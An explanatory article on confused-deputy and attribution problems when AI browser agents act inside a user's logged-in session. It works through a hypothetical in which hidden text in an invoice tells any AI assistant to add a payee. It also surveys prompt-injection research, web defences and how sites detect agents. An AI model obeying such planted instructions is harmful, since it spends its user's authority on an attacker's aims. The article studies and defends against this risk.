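# Confused-deputy problems when an AI agent and its user share a computer session

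## How an AI agent works inside a person's signed-in session

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen or the web page and issuing clicks and keystrokes. People use them to fill in forms, collect figures from several websites, book appointments and update business records. Much of that work requires a login, so the agent often acts in a browser or on a desktop where its user has already signed in. Websites then treat the agent's clicks as the user's, allow it to do whatever the user may do, and usually record the result under the user's name.

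An agent working inside a user's signed-in session creates two problems. The first is that someone other than the user, such as a colleague or the writer of a web page, may get the agent to use the user's permissions for their own purposes. Security researchers call a program in that position a confused deputy, meaning that it uses authority from one party on an object or request chosen by another party who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler. The second problem arises when someone later wants to know who took an action and the records don't establish it. Neither problem requires a break-in, and both arise from two ordinary mechanisms, the loop that drives the agent and the login that a website remembers.

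### The loop

The AI model inside such an agent takes in text and images and outputs text, which a conventional program around it turns into mouse and keyboard events in the browser.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on its model Claude, describes the exchange between the developer's program and the model. The program sends the model a task, such as saving a picture to the desktop, and a set of 17 actions the model may request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel position, typing a string or scrolling. The model replies with one or more requests. The program carries them out in order, sends back the results (a fresh screenshot or a short acknowledgment) and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a request or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

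*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis from Microsoft, divides the same loop into five steps. The agent captures the screen or the page's structure, combines that with the task, its memory and the history so far, reasons about what to do next, acts, and observes the effect. Problems can enter at the second step because the user's request, the words on the page and whatever the agent has kept from earlier work all feed into the same decision about what to click.

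In its guide to computer use, OpenAI tells developers that text in a page cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. Developers have to enforce that rule because the model may fail to. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images even when they conflict with its instructions. Text that an agent reads and follows as if it were its user's instruction is called prompt injection. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist it and automatically checks the screenshots Claude receives, but still advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions.

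A single round can also hold several actions. Claude can request a click, some typing and then a screenshot in one reply. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script that operates the page. An agent may therefore fill in and submit a form before it next looks at the screen, and before a person watching has much chance to object. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action rather than once per round.

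### The session

A website takes no part in this loop. It receives requests from a browser and has to work out whose they are.

Dana, who keeps the books for a small firm, opens the firm's accounting site and enters her password and perhaps a code from her phone. The site checks these to establish who is signing in, a step called authentication. It then gives her browser a cookie, a string of characters too long to guess, which the browser attaches to every later request. The site uses the cookie to find Dana's account and treats the request as hers without asking for the password again. This signed-in state is called a session. On a desktop computer, the equivalent is the unlocked desktop.

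Authorization is a separate check on what the signed-in user may do. Dana's account may read invoices and add payees, while a trainee's account might only read invoices. When Dana's browser submits the form for a new payee, the site matches the cookie to the account "dana", confirms that the account may add payees, makes the change, and logs the account, the action and the time. The site authenticated Dana once, possibly hours ago. It checks authorization on each request, but always against the account that the cookie belongs to, so neither check distinguishes a form submitted by Dana from one submitted by an agent in her browser.

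The login is also separate from the agent's conversation. OpenAI tells developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a browser session or a login. A new conversation can also start in a browser that is still signed in from an old one. Jones and colleagues treat this as the typical case. They assume an agent inside a trusted user session, with stored cookies and a lasting memory, where nobody has to log in again between tasks and nothing enforces fine-grained limits on what the user has delegated.

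### Three arrangements

How an agent and its user come to share a session depends mostly on where the browser runs and who can give the agent tasks.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs in the user's own browser. Claude in Chrome, for example, is an extension that acts with the user's existing logins, which lets it reach internal dashboards and vendor portals, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions the extension needs. The important one is Chrome's debugger, which lets the extension press buttons, type and take screenshots. By default, the extension carries out actions that pass a safety check and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. It can also run tasks on a schedule and keep working while the user is in another tab.

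One permission lets the extension put its tabs in a coloured group so that the user can tell them from her own, but the colour appears only on her screen. Another lets the extension identify itself to Anthropic's servers. None of the listed permissions has the stated purpose of identifying the extension to the site where it clicks.

OpenAI's Chrome extension similarly lets Codex, the company's coding agent, use the signed-in state of Chrome on sites such as Gmail and Salesforce, and by default Codex asks before using each new site, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. In October 2026 OpenAI gave the extension to ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, which can now control tabs where the user has already signed in, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. OpenAI keeps whatever enters the conversation,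 such as page text, screenshots and the model's requests, but no separate complete record of what the extension does in Chrome. *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), from the Spanish news site OKDiario, describes the same policy after the October update. Google's Gemini also offers automated browsing in Chrome, according to Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026).

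An agent that controls the whole desktop can reach files and programs as well as websites. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* observes that agents on a user's own machine generally inherit all of that user's privileges, which people rarely share even with those they trust.

In a second arrangement, such as ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, the browser runs on the provider's computers and the user can take it over. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the logins on the user's device, so the user signs in separately. She types her password into a secure form that sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Later tasks can use the login until it expires or she clears it. The agent can keep working after she closes her laptop, and if it gets stuck, she can take control from her phone.

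Some websites block the cloud browser and others explicitly allow it, so sites can at least sometimes distinguish it from an ordinary browser. But the user can take over the same browser, so recognising it doesn't show whether Dana or ChatGPT pressed the button.

The third arrangement is an assistant that keeps running and takes requests from several people. OpenAI's *Agents API*, a service for developers, provides the durable session this requires, in which an agent finishes one task and then accepts another. The service isn't a team assistant by itself, but if a developer connects one such agent to an office chat channel and lets it work in a browser where one employee has signed in, everybody in the channel can reach that employee's accounts through the agent.

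Product names in this field don't last long, but the arrangements behind them have. The Microsoft study tested Operator, which OpenAI folded into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that this product is no longer available either. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the shutdown date for Atlas, OpenAI's own browser.

### Dana and the payee

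Suppose Dana's firm has an agent that takes requests from the whole office. One morning it is working in Dana's browser, where she is signed in to the accounting site, and she asks it to summarise this month's invoices. This is an ordinary request, and Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives a very similar example, in which Claude opens several vendor portals, reads each invoice and builds a budget spreadsheet. Five minutes later, the accounting site's log contains the line "dana added a payee".

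A payee is an account to which the firm can send money, so somebody will want to know where this one came from. At least four histories would explain it:

- Dana clicked. While the agent read invoices in one tab, she opened the payee form in another and filled it in herself.
- Dana told the agent to do it. She saw a new supplier in the summary and typed a second request.
- Text in an invoice steered the agent. The sender had included a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that told any AI assistant reading the file to register a certain bank account.
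- Lee, a colleague, had told the agent to do it. Earlier that morning Lee had asked it to add the payee the next time it was in the accounting site, and the agent kept the request until Dana's session gave it the chance.

In all four histories, a browser submits the payee form to the accounting site with Dana's cookie attached. The site finds the account "dana", confirms that the account may add payees, and logs the account, the action and the time. These details are the same in all four histories, so the log entry is equally likely under each. If the firm's accountant thought beforehand that a click by Dana was ten times as probable as a booby-trapped invoice, the entry gives no reason to change those odds.

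When an agent acts inside a user's signed-in session, neither the system nor the services it reaches can tell whether the user or the agent initiated an action. Jones and colleagues call this identity ambiguity.

Attribution means tracing an action to those responsible for it. This requires establishing who performed the action, whose instruction caused it, and whose authority (the set of actions a system will let somebody carry out) it used. When a person works alone at a keyboard, the three answers are nearly always the same, so one name in a log is enough, but they differ when an agent is in the session.

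| What happened | Who performed it | Whose instruction caused it | Whose authority it used | Line in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana clicked | Dana | Dana's | Dana's | dana added a payee |
| Dana told the agent | The agent | Dana's | Dana's | dana added a payee |
| An invoice steered the agent | The agent | The invoice writer's | Dana's | dana added a payee |
| Lee told the agent | The agent | Lee's | Dana's | dana added a payee |

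The site checked only whose authority each action used, and every row of the log records that correctly. But "Dana added a payee" reads as though Dana performed the action, when the site can confirm only that something used Dana's account to add one. The log could not have named the agent, because the agent has no account on the site. In security terms, a principal is a person or program to which the system can assign permissions and actions, and the agent is not one. Lee may well be a principal, but the site never received a request from Lee's account.

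Real cases may not fit the table neatly. For example, the agent might have misread Dana's request and added the payee though nobody wanted it, in which case there is no good answer to who gave the instruction.

Safeguards on the agent's side could also have intervened. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude asks for permission before it accesses financial sites. Anthropic also describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, which blocks actions that don't match the user's original request. Adding a payee is a poor match for a request to summarise invoices, so the booby-trapped invoice might well fail. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation in the chat before an action that creates a financial commitment. These measures make some of the histories less likely, but they don't change the line if the action goes through, because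 the confirmation appears in the agent's chat, not in the accounting site's records.

Other records may distinguish the agent's requests from Dana's. Web servers often log the network address and browser type of each request, and an agent in a cloud browser would normally show a different address from Dana's laptop. If the agent runs in her own Chrome, though, its requests and hers come from the same browser on the same machine.

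How to interpret Lee's request depends largely on whether Lee's own account is allowed to add payees, which the log line doesn't show. If it is, the log records the wrong name, but Lee gained nothing that the site would have refused. If it isn't, Lee has used the agent to add a payee on Dana's authority, and the agent has been a confused deputy.

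## The confused deputy problem and why a signed-in agent has it

The term confused deputy comes from an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy says his account is nearly true, with some inessential details changed.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file where it would write debugging information.

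The company wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file of its own, (SYSX)STAT. For this the compiler needed permission to write in the system directory. The engineers gave it one called home files license, which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. The accident then took four steps:

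1. A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had home files license and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging information over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the engineers would have to extend it whenever they added one. The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers later gave the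 compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging file and Tymshare's to write the statistics. But its request to open a file contained only a name, so the operating system could not determine which authority to apply.

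Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority would then properly fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that required permission. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

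Designation means naming the object that an action will affect. In Hardy's case, the customer supplied the designation and Tymshare supplied the authority, but nothing checked whether that authority was meant to be used on the object the customer had named. The booby-trapped invoice in Dana's browser works the same way. Her session supplies the authority to add payees, the invoice supplies the bank account, and the accounting site checks only that Dana may add payees.

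### Access lists and capabilities

Most computer systems separate designation from authority by design. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain why in *Capability Myths Demolished*, starting with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each file. Each cell shows whether that user may read or write that file. A system can store the table by column, so that each file carries a list of the users who may use it, called an access control list (access list for short), or by row, so that each user or program holds a list of its own permissions.

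Miller and colleagues point out that the two methods differ in how a program refers to a file, although many people had concluded that they were equivalent because they contain the same table. With access lists, the permissions are stored with the file and refer to users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name. Anyone can type a name, even for a file they may not open. When a program holds its own permissions, each permission can refer directly to a file, so one item can both identify the file and grant the right to use it. An unforgeable item of this kind is called a capability.

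Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. Login cookies are also ambient, according to Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an undated essay from a site on capability security, because whoever makes the request never specifies which authority to use. An agent that presses the button in Dana's browser therefore uses her authority over payees without having to select it.

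Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so typing its name achieves nothing. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to do something similar on present-day Unix systems. A small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to look it up by name.

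These repairs make two separate improvements. The first removes ambient authority, so the compiler can hold one key for billing and another for debugging, but it still has to use the right one. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key until a door opens can still become a confused deputy. The second improvement, joining designation to authority, achieves more. If nobody can name a file without also supplying the right to use it, an attacker can't name a file they have no right to and get a deputy to open it.

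Close (2009) argued more broadly in *ACLs Don't*, a paper from HP Laboratories, that access lists can't yield correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as a message passes from one party to the next. For instance, if an invoice writer steers an agent into sending a request to the accounting site, the request that arrives contains no record of the invoice writer's part.

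The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected *ACLs don't*, according to the paper's page. In a debate about web standards that December, Stachowiak, who worked at Apple, objected that the literature on capabilities mostly concerned whether they had technical flaws and didn't settle how to design secure systems. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* has since applied the idea to AI agents, recommending combining designation with authorization to remove confused deputies among them.

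### What capabilities leave open

Capabilities stop an attacker from naming an object that the attacker has no right to use. But an attacker may also be able to influence what a deputy does with an object it already holds. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. It considers every memory location that an attacker would like to change and requires one of two things to be true:

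- the attacker's code makes no difference to what ends up there, or
- the attacker could have written the same value there directly.

In the first case there is no attack on that location, and in the second the attacker doesn't need a deputy.

Rajani and colleagues then use a small programming language to show that capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler but not every confused deputy attack. In one example, a privileged program copies whatever it finds in location A into location B. The attacker has a capability to write to A but has none for B. If the attacker puts 42 into A, the program copies it into B, although the attacker never named B. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes an attacker's text into a protected database. In another example, the privileged program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that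 the attacker controls.

An agent that reads invoices and can add payees resembles these programs more than it resembles Hardy's compiler. Suppose the firm replaced the agent's access to Dana's session with a capability to add payees. The invoice's writer could exploit that capability without naming or possessing it, because the invoice would only have to influence whether the agent used it and for which bank account. The invoice could influence much less if the capability covered only one payee, chosen by Dana beforehand. So whether capabilities help an agent depends mostly on how narrow they are.

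Rajani and colleagues propose tracking influence instead. Their system labels each value with the least trusted source that has affected it, and refuses to write attacker-influenced values to protected locations. A version with less overhead tracks only direct copying. The full version also tracks influence through the program's choices, such as the one between 41 and 42, and prevents every attack that their definition covers.

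It would be hard to do the same for an agent, because its model takes in the user's request and the page together. If every click after reading an invoice carried the invoice's label, the agent could do almost nothing with what it had read. Dana also wants the invoices to influence the agent, since it couldn't summarize them otherwise. Rajani and colleagues allow for influence that a deputy accepts on purpose, which they call endorsement. For example, Hardy's compiler might properly charge more for a longer program. With an agent, someone has to decide which influences to endorse, and a request like "deal with this month's invoices" leaves most of that undecided.

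Names also cause problems. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, points out in the mailing-list discussion *String processing errors* (2026) that what looks like an ordinary directory may be a link to somewhere else. He thinks that changing what a name refers to can cause almost any problem that ambient authority can.

### Forged requests and misdirected clicks

Web browsers were confused deputies long before AI agents used them. Barth (2010) defines cross-site request forgery as an attack in which the attacker disrupts the integrity of the user's session with a website by injecting network requests through the user's browser.

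An attacker could target Dana this way by making a web page with a hidden form, addressed to her accounting site and filled in with the attacker's bank account. When Dana visits the page, a script submits the form. Her browser attaches her cookie, and the site adds the attacker's account as a payee. The browser is the deputy here, using the authority of Dana's cookie to add a payee designated by the attacker's page.

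According to Waterken, the most popular defence is for the site to put an unguessable secret in its genuine form and reject any submission without it. A browser rule called the same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, so the attacker can't copy the secret. The secret replaces some of the ambient authority with authority that the request must include explicitly.

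In another defence, the browser reports which site a request came from, and the receiving site decides whether to trust it. Miller objected in the standards debate that this sort of defence only postpones the problem by one level. Close explained that the problem can return when sites exchange messages, because a site that copies an identifier from another site's response into its own request can become a confused deputy. The request comes from the trusted site, but someone else chose the object it acts on. A browser agent does much the same whenever it copies an account number from one page into a form on another.

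Clickjacking tricks the user into pressing the button. The attacker shows Dana a simple game and lays a transparent copy of the real accounting page, loaded from the real site, over it. She thinks she is clicking on the game, but her click lands on a button on the accounting page. Websites can prevent this by forbidding other sites to display their pages inside a frame. Waterken's preferred defense was to give each page with a privileged button an unguessable address, so that an attacker couldn't load it.

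### Why the genuine form gets through

An agent that follows the instructions planted in the invoice doesn't need to forge anything. It opens the accounting site in a tab, and the browser attaches Dana's cookie. The site sends its real form, including the secret, and the agent fills in the form and submits it.

The web's defences don't stop this request. It carries the correct secret because it comes from the genuine form on the accounting site's own page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), which reports experiments on signed-in browser agents, explains why these defences fail. A defence that ties a request to the site's own form can't separate the agent's request from the user's, because both use that form. A ban on frames doesn't apply to an agent that opens the page directly. Both defences work by detecting requests that come from the wrong place, so they miss a request the agent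 makes from the site's own page.

The agent also gets around the same-origin policy, since it reads text on one site and acts on another. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) traces part of the problem to how agents see pages. A browser keeps an advertisement from another site separate from the surrounding page, but an agent may receive the whole page as one text or image, in which the advertisement and the checkout button look alike. Once the agent follows instructions in such content, the policy becomes "effectively useless", as the paper puts it, quoting the browser maker Brave.

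Steering an agent may even be easier than forging a request. A forger has to know which fields the accounting site's form contains. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, notes that someone manipulating a language model can describe the desired result in ordinary language and let the model work out the request.

Hossen concludes that websites have treated a valid session as evidence that the account holder chose the details of a request, and that this inference fails once an agent is in the session. A site could still ask Dana for a fresh code from her phone before it adds a payee, which would probably help if the agent couldn't access the phone. Hossen's experiments didn't include this step.

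### When an agent is a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem using a set of permissions, *R*. If the pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to *R*, then *x* may access *y*. An agent whose action reaches some target is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. For example, an employee may ask an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If it answers the question, it has used its own permission for someone who lacks one.

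The user's request must also cause the agent's action. Otherwise an agent that consulted the database for its regular administrative work would count as confused whenever a junior employee was using it. Siu and colleagues describe two functions that would determine whether the request caused the action. One identifies which inputs served as instructions for an action, and the other traces each input to its source. They present both as ideals, which real systems can only approximate.

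The definition becomes more useful for signed-in agents if it covers anyone whose words direct the agent. It then has three parts:

1. The requester lacks permission to perform the action on the object.
2. The agent has that permission.
3. The request makes the agent use it on that object.

Hardy's customer and the writer of the invoice both meet this condition. Lee does too, if Lee's account may not add payees. Siu and colleagues' version would exclude the invoice, because Dana, the user, does have permission. They classify such cases as indirect prompt injection, which in their framework requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Hossen and *Silent Egress* call the same thing a confused deputy. The broader condition covers two situations that need different remedies.

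In one, the agent has more authority than the person asking. Lee's request and the question about salaries are both examples. The remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of whoever is asking. That requires the agent to know who is asking, which becomes harder when several people share the agent.

In the other, the agent has exactly its user's authority and a third party steers it. Checking Dana's permissions doesn't catch the invoice, because she is allowed to add payees and an access list doesn't record whether she wanted this one. *Silent Egress* says that in traditional cases it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while here it is unclear what the principal intended.

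Her wishes may not be precise enough to settle the matter either. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page includes an instruction to pay with the card ending in 9876. The user wanted the ingredients, but they count following that instruction as a violation because only the user should choose the card.

Their combined formula is more lenient. Its clause on the source of instructions accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task. This purchase does, so the exception lets a web page choose the card. Without some such exception, though, an agent that followed a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F would be committing a security violation.

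Hossen uses a stricter rule for actions that give someone access to an account. Such an action is authorized only if the user's task states the important details, such as which program gets access to which account. A request to complete whatever setup steps a page lists therefore authorizes none of these actions, even when the page is legitimate. By the same principle, Dana couldn't ask the agent to add a supplier and take the bank account number from the invoice. She would have to state the number herself, which is safer but leaves her with some of the work she wanted to hand over.

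### How attribution bears on the problem

An accurate record of who did what doesn't prevent a confused deputy. Even if Tymshare had logged that a certain customer ran the compiler, supplied the name (SYSX)BILL and caused the compiler to write there under its home files license, the billing records would still be gone. Similarly, an accounting site could record that an agent added a payee on Dana's authority because of instructions in an invoice, but that record wouldn't stop the agent from adding the payee.

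A poor record doesn't mean that the action itself went wrong. If Dana tells the agent to add a supplier and it adds the right one, she has the supplier she asked for, even though the log is wrong about who added it.

Capabilities don't automatically provide attribution either. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which Alice gives Bob access to a resource through an intermediary, and Bob passes that access on to Ted. Alice can cut off both at once. But the arrangement alone doesn't show whether Bob or Ted sent a particular message, because the capability proves only that the sender is allowed to send it.

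A service does need labels to treat an agent differently from its user. Dana's firm might want a rule that she can add payees but an agent in her browser can't, or that the agent needs her confirmation first. The accounting site can't apply either rule if her requests and the agent's both arrive as "dana". Hossen proposes that a service compare each access request with what the user's task authorized. To do that, the service has to be told that an agent is controlling the session, and it has to receive the terms of the task through a channel that web pages can't write to.

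Labels also help to uncover misuse afterwards. Suppose the firm discovers the booby-trapped invoice a month later and wants to know what else it caused. The accounting site has a month of entries under Dana's name, some made by her and some by the agent. If the site had marked the agent's entries, the firm could rule out the ones Dana made herself. It would still have to work out whether each remaining entry followed instructions from the invoice, Dana or Lee, because the label would show only that the agent made it.

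## Where the difference between user and agent disappears

To mark an agent's entries in its log, the accounting site would need information about which requests the agent made. That information is available on Dana's computer. The program that runs the agent can record every click the agent makes, and the agent's clicks usually enter her browser by a different route from her mouse clicks. But each layer of software passes on only what the next one needs to work, and a web page works without information about who clicked.

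Suppose the agent in Dana's Chrome is about to press "Save payee".

### From the model to the browser

The click begins as the model's request to click at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down. Every such request goes through the program around the model, which can store it with the time, the task and the preceding screenshot. If somebody keeps this trace, it is the best evidence of what the agent did. The accounting site never receives it, and the provider may not have a complete copy either, as OpenAI's policy for its Chrome extension shows. The trace also records only the agent's actions, so if Dana clicks something between two screenshots, the second one shows a changed page but not what changed it.

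An agent that controls the whole desktop usually gives its clicks to the operating system, which delivers them to the program in use. On Windows, a program that monitors mouse events can check a flag on each one to learn whether other software injected it, according to Microsoft's reference page *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*. A second flag shows whether the injecting program ran at a lower integrity level, Windows' term for how far it trusts a program. *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the same two flags for keystrokes.

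A program can also check where the input it is handling came from by calling a Windows function that Microsoft describes in *GetCurrentInputMessageSource function (winuser.h)*. The possible results include "hardware" and "injected", but "hardware" also covers input injected by a program with the UIAccess setting, which exists for accessibility software such as screen readers. Windows would therefore label input from an agent built with that setting the same way as input from a physical mouse. The "injected" label doesn't identify the program responsible, so a macro recorder can get the same label as an agent.

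Chrome could read the Windows mark when it receives the click, but the event it then creates for the web page has no field for the mark, so the mark doesn't reach the page. Dana's employer could still install software on her computer that saves the marks, which would help with some desktop agents.

Having Windows mark simulated clicks wouldn't help with the agent in this example. Claude's extension sends its clicks through Chrome's debugger, so they start inside the browser and Windows has nothing to mark.

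### Inside the browser

Chrome accepts commands from debuggers and from automation frameworks such as Playwright and Selenium, which let a program operate a browser. Click commands arrive through a different channel from mouse movements, so the browser could tell them apart at this point.

The browser gives the page one relevant value, navigator.webdriver, which is meant to be true while an automation framework controls the browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,383 visits to test websites, most by 12 automated tools and some by people. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer were consistently detectable, mainly through well-known signals such as this one. But the value describes the whole browser, so if it were true in a window that Dana shares with an agent, it would be true for her clicks as well.

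The page then receives the click as an event with a property called isTrusted, which is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script created it with the page's own programming functions. When a click is sent through Chrome's debugger, the browser generates the event as it normally would, so isTrusted is true even if no person clicked. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, and they describe the events that such agents produce as trusted.

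A page can get more information from what happens around an event. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that Claude's extension by default fills a text field without any keystrokes, so the page detects only that the field's value changed. A script on the accounting site could detect the missing keystrokes, but password managers and browser autofill also fill fields without them.

### The request and the log

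Pressing the button makes the browser send the form to the accounting site. The request includes Dana's cookie and a User-Agent string, which gives the browser's name and version and sometimes the operating system. That string describes Dana's Chrome whether Dana or the agent is operating it.

The agent's encrypted connection also looks the same as the user's. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list varies between browsers, and a server can condense it into a short code called a TLS fingerprint. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, people using Chrome produced three fingerprints, and Claude's extension in the same version of Chrome produced the same three. Agents running on a user's machine also had that machine's network address.

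Hosted browsers were easier to recognise. ChatGPT's agent had a TLS fingerprint that no other tool shared, a fixed screen size of 1280 by 960 pixels, and 13 processor cores. Its requests also carried two signed headers that identified it.

The site can log only what reaches its server. Mouse movements, keystrokes and isTrusted values don't reach it unless the site adds a script to collect and send them.

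A site that adds the script must still match the script's data to its log. Fayolle and colleagues matched theirs by network address, User-Agent and cookie within a two-minute window. That worked because each of their visits had only one visitor. Dana and her agent share all three, so if both submit a form within the same two minutes, the site can assign her mouse movements to the agent's request. A site could avoid this by giving each form its own identifier and storing it with both the script's data and the log entry.

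Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator on a page they had built and found that its click was indistinguishable from a real user's in downstream logs.

### When the user takes over

So far every click has belonged entirely to Dana or to the agent. A hosted browser that both can control, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, also allows them to share a single action. A payee might be added like this:

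1. The agent opens the accounting site and reaches the login page. Dana enters her password, and the site puts its cookie in the hosted browser.
2. The agent opens the payee form and copies in a supplier's name and bank account number from an invoice.
3. Dana takes control from her phone, sees that two digits are wrong, corrects them and hands the browser back.
4. The agent presses "Save payee".

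When somebody submits a web form, the browser sends the form's current values without any record of who entered them. The accounting site therefore receives one request, with one name and one account number, and writes one line in its log. Attributing the whole request to either the user or the agent would be wrong, because each did part of it.

| Part of the submission | Where it came from | Who entered it |
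|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The invoice | The agent |
| Bank account number | The invoice, apart from two digits | The agent, then Dana |
| Payment currency | The form's default setting | Nobody |
| Press of the button | The task | The agent |

The order could just as easily be reversed, with the agent filling in the form and Dana pressing the button. She might also have looked at the account number, thought it was right and left it alone. In that case she would have approved the most important part of the submission without doing anything software could record.

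The agent's trace fills in some of this, since it contains the model's requests to type the name and number and to press the button. Dana's correction isn't among them because the model didn't request it. An investigator could infer the correction from two screenshots with different account numbers, if the trace also records when control passed between the agent and Dana. Otherwise, a script on the page or the agent misreading a digit could also explain the difference.

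A fuller record would give Dana less privacy. OpenAI's secure sign-in form hides her password from the model, which is clearly right for passwords. A provider could extend that protection to everything she does while in control by taking no screenshots until she hands the browser back, but the trace would then be blank for the period when she changed the account number. A reasonable compromise for ordinary forms would be to record when she took over and which fields changed, but not their contents.

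Takeover also makes the markers for synthetic input unreliable. Dana can't touch a mouse on the computer running the hosted browser, so when she taps on her phone, software has to send the tap to that computer and reproduce it there, just as software reproduces the model's clicks. If the hosted browser marked synthetic input, it might well mark both. Signed requests have the same problem if the browser signs everything it sends, because the signature covers both Dana's corrections and the agent's typing.

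In Dana's own Chrome, there may be no handover to record, since she can reach for the mouse whenever she likes.

### Detecting an agent by its behaviour

If nothing in the request identifies the agent, a site can still try to recognise it by how it moves the pointer and types. Companies have long used such methods against bots, automated programs that scrape websites or try stolen passwords.

The differences are currently large. Wang and colleagues built a test website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, had seven agents complete 1,000 trials each, and compared these with 546 sessions by 56 students. The students' pointers moved continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target and clicked. Agents that entered text one key at a time typed far faster and more evenly than people. Browser Use, an open-source agent, averaged about 5 milliseconds between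 keys, and Claude averaged less than one when told to type instead of filling fields directly.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish human visitors from agents and to identify which agent was visiting. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of each class it found, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 using only browser characteristics, such as fonts and screen size, 0.999 using only behaviour, and 1 using both.

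Fayolle and colleagues had more success with browser characteristics. With those alone, their classifier identified the type of visitor 93% of the time, compared with 60% using the network address and 45% using the TLS fingerprint. Combining all three raised this to 99%. The two studies' results probably differ largely because of which agents shared a computer. Three of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

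Neither result shows that browser characteristics can separate Dana from an agent in her own browser. The students in the first study used their own computers, so a classifier could partly learn whose computer was whose. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the lack of overlap as evidence that people and agents never share a fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues used the same two machines for people and local agents, but in separate visits. A browser that looks different because it has an extension installed still looks different when Dana uses it herself.

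Choudhary and colleagues first trained ordinary detectors to separate humans from bots, then tested them on agents. One kind of detector classified 39% of the agent sessions as human, and two others misclassified 35% and 30%, but a fourth caught them all. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, with examples to learn from, their detectors identified every agent session. Another weakness of this comparison is that the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while Claude filled in forms, read articles and scrolled, so some of the difference between the two groups may have come from the task. The bots were also simulated, though this matters less for telling agents from people.

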